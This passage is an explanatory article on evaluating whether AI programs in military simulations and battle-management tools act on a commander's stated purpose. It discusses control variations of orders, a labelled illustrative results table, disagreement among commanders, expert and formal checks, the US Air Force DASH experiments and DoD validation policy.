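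| Bridge taken early, enemy approaching | Block with two platoons and hold the bridge with one; or hold with all three and urge the brigade to cross at once | Leave the bridge unguarded; wait without reporting |

Company A may go to the ford, which is the right action, without the program having used the purpose to choose it. Richard and colleagues describe a system that changes its priorities during an operation. The change might follow from new intelligence or from misreading the commander's intent, and an observer would see the same output in both cases. *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain* (2026) raises a similar problem with agents that remember earlier events, because an unexpected action may mean the agent had more information than its operator or made a mistake.

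Asking Shattuck's officers for their reasons showed which decisions had matched the commander's intent only by coincidence. Asking is less reliable with a language model, because its explanation may not reflect how it reached the decision. A better check is to change the purpose stated in the order, keep everything else the same and see whether the model's action changes.

The altered order could read: "Company A seizes the road bridge by 06:00 so that the enemy cannot use it. At the end of the operation the brigade holds the near bank." If the bridge is then destroyed, the enemy can't use it, so Company A has no reason to check whether the ford can carry the brigade's vehicles. It might still watch the ford in case the enemy tries to cross there. A second control changes only the wording, for example by replacing "so that the brigade can cross" with "in order to enable the brigade's crossing",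 and should leave Company A's action unchanged.

The invented results below show how often Company A checked the ford as a crossing for the brigade after the bridge was destroyed. They cover three programs, with 50 runs of each version.

| Version of the order | Program that uses the purpose | Program that always looks for a ford | Program that reacts to wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 44 | 44 | 44 |
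| Original, run again | 43 | 45 | 43 |
| Same purpose, new wording | 42 | 43 | 21 |
| New purpose | 3 | 42 | 6 |
| No purpose | 12 | 44 | 10 |

If tested only on the original order, all three programs would pass with 88%. Only the controls show that one looks for a ford whatever the order says and another depends on a familiar phrase. Questions about doctrine, like those Park and colleagues wrote for SALUTE, might not distinguish the programs either, because all three could answer questions about river crossings equally well.

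The second row shows how much the results vary between identical runs, and a control has to produce a larger difference than that. Many published results fail this check. Richard and colleagues cite a review of ten recent designs for coordinating AI agents, in which the reported effects of seven were smaller than the variation between runs.

If a program never goes to the ford, testers should first check that its map shows the ford and that it has a command for sending a patrol. They also need many different orders, because a thousand runs of the bridge order measure only how the program handles that order. A comparison between officers and software would need about 100 independent responses from each to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as 34% versus 53%.

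### When commanders disagree about the answer

The test depends on working out the commander's answer from the order, which may not be possible. Orvis, Ruark and Ratwani (2014), in *Scenario-based Training for Development of Leader-Subordinate Mental Models and Cohesion*, distinguish explicit intent, which is what the commander states, from implicit intent, which includes the expectations and limits the commander leaves unsaid. Two commanders could therefore issue identical statements and want different things. Subordinates usually learn a commander's implicit intent over months of working together, often through mistakes.

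A program that receives only the written order lacks this experience. Testers can find out how much it matters by giving the same order and event to several commanders who answer independently. Suppose six of ten would send Company A to the ford and four would have it wait for instructions. A program that always chooses the ford agrees with 60% of them, and no fixed answer could do better. Two commanders picked at random would agree only 47% of the time (21 of the 45 possible pairs). A match rate of 60% would look poor without this comparison.

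If the commander who wrote the order is one of the four, the program has failed to do what its commander wanted. But most officers would have read the order as the program did, so the remedy is a clearer order. If all ten officers agree and the program differs, the fault is more likely in the program.

Averaging the commanders' answers would hide this information. In Epstein's experiment, a panel of four AI judges changed 40 of the rulebook's 378 outcomes, but the total number of successes changed by only 8. The spread of the judges' ratings also did not show which rulings were fragile. Testers should therefore publish the individual answers and reasons along with the overall rate.

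Orvis and colleagues also tried to reduce such disagreements among people. They designed a folding card that helps a company commander invent a scenario, ask the unit's leaders a series of "what if" questions and discuss the thinking behind each reply. In interviews, they had found that many commanders asked one question after another without discussing why an answer did or didn't fit their intent. In a field study with 166 soldiers in 49 teams, shared interpretation of the commander's intent improved after two hours with the card. A program could receive a commander's answers to similar questions before the test, as long as the test used new questions.

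### Experts, history and formal checks

The most common alternative is to have experts watch the simulated units and judge whether they behave sensibly. Experts can notice faults that nobody thought to test for. But they usually see a plan that is working, as in CADET's blind comparison with human staffs, whereas the purpose behind a plan matters most when the plan fails. They can also approve a convincing story without checking the records behind it, which was a risk in NATO's pilot wargame.

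*Automated Battle Planning for Combat Models with Maneuver and Fire Support* (Harder, 2017) combined expert-style review with measurement. Its planner added supporting fire to an existing movement plan to reduce the risk to the moving units. The resulting plans improved the simulated results and had some realistic features that nobody had programmed directly. This is good evidence about the planner's use of supporting fire, but the planner did not decide where the units should go or why.

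AI judges can review far more runs than officers can, but Richard and colleagues report that none did well on every type of task in the first benchmark to compare such judges with expert ratings of agents' behaviour. The judges' verdicts also changed when testers reworded the grading instructions but kept the same meaning. Richard and colleagues recommend using AI judges to explore results and choose which cases people should look at, but advise against using them to certify a system.

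Testers can draw on historical cases for real orders and confusion. In Dayan's Sinai campaign, for example, a brigade watched while two others fought for an objective. A tester could give a program the watching brigade's orders and information, and see whether it joined the fight, carried on with its own mission or asked what to do.

The historical record would not settle which answer was right. Dayan criticised the lack of coordination when he already knew how the campaign had gone, and he might have judged it differently on the day. The record also contains the result of only one choice. A language model may repeat the campaign from its training text, as in League and Dawson's Napoleonic games. Changing the names and the map would make this less likely, but every change makes the historical result less useful as a standard.

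Formal checks compare a plan or an action with a precisely written rule. For example, a checker can stop the program from carrying out an action that needs prior authorisation. A formal proof can cover every possible case within its model, which no number of test runs can do. Richard and colleagues suggest using such methods for the outer limits of a system's behaviour, because a mission goal in ordinary language is less specific than the property a checker has to prove.

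In the bridge example, a rule that at least one platoon must stay at the bridge until the brigade is across would stop Company A from leaving the bridge unguarded in the early-capture case. But the same rule would also keep a platoon there after the enemy destroys the bridge. A checker can enforce the rule in both cases without testing whether the rule still serves the order's purpose.

A plan can also pass every formal check and then fail against an enemy that reacts. Huang and colleagues argue that testing against a scripted opponent can turn into a "one-sided target-shooting procedure". Testing a plan against the opponent they trained can show that the plan is fragile, but not that its target no longer matters.

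### The Air Force's Decision Advantage Sprints

The US Air Force has compared people and software directly in a series of two-week experiments called Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. In each, software teams watch battle managers work and then build tools to help them. The second sprint, in the summer of 2025, covered choosing a weapon for a known target. The third, in September 2025, covered longer plans, such as those for carrying out a long-range strike or moving aircraft to another base.

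| | DASH 2 | DASH 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Time taken by software | About 8 seconds | Under 1 minute |
| Time taken by people | About 16 minutes | About 19 minutes |
| Valid options from software | About as accurate as people | Up to 97% |
| Valid options from people | No percentage given | 48% |

The DASH 3 figures come from Henley (2026), in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*. The DASH 2 accuracy result comes from the Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025), which adds that one change to an algorithm would have raised a tool's share of valid recommendations from 70% to more than 90%. Major General Robert Claude, who took part for the Space Force, gave the DASH 2 times in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*. He was more cautious about quality, saying the software's plans "weren't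 necessarily completely viable". For example, he said a tool might recommend an infrared-guided weapon without allowing for cloud.

The gain in speed is too large to doubt. The comparison of quality in DASH 3 is less certain, because it sets the best tools (97%) against people's typical performance (48%). Henley doesn't say how many plans the Air Force judged or who judged them. The simulation also did not fully include weather, which caused the fault in the general's example. Instead, staff introduced events such as airfield closures by hand.

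Henley writes that plans should align with the commander's intent, but the published percentages measure whether the plans were viable and tactically valid. A plan to destroy a radar can be valid even if the attack it was meant to protect has been cancelled. So the 48% can't be compared with the 34% in Shattuck's study, which measured something else.

The Air Force has since made the experiments more complex. In May 2026 it linked three tools that identified targets, matched weapons to them and generated plans. DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026) quotes a captain whose team completed five or six taskings in the time that one used to take, though analysts were still analyzing the data. According to Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, the scenarios can also include rules of engagement that change in real time. Colonel John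 Ohlund, who directs the series, wants future problems to have "no perfect answer". Such scenarios could test whether the tools follow intent if the Air Force asked commanders for their answers beforehand and published how often the tools matched them.

### Rules for validating simulated behaviour

American defence rules divide the approval of a simulation into three parts. Verification checks that the developers built the model as specified, validation checks that it represents the real world well enough for its intended use, and accreditation is the official decision to use it. The current policy is the Department of Defense's *DoD Modeling and Simulation Verification, Validation, and Accreditation* (2024), which took effect on 17 September 2024 and replaced an instruction from 2009. A separate manual, the Department of Defense's *Modeling and Simulation Verification, Validation, and Accreditation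 for Operational Test and Evaluation* (2024), followed in December and covers simulations used in operational and live-fire tests.

The Department of Defense (2025) also has a guidebook for engineers and analysts on testing during development. It recommends good practices but does not prescribe a standard method, so a test team can choose its own evidence.

This freedom is useful for a new kind of test, but it also lets a team choose a method its program will pass. Validation works best for physical models, where engineers can compare a simulated shell with a real one. Campbell and Bolton found wide agreement that simulated people needed validation, but much less agreement on what evidence was enough. As early as 1998, a panel of the National Academies called for a formal procedure to accredit models of human behaviour, supported by measures of performance that applied equally to simulations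 and live exercises.

The blocked-task test could supply one such measure. Officers in a field exercise and a program in a simulation can receive the same order and face the same two events, and the same commander can set the standard for both. A program could then count as a realistic subordinate if it matched the intent about as often as real company commanders do, even if that is only a third of the time. A program meant to advise a commander should have to match the intent more often than that.
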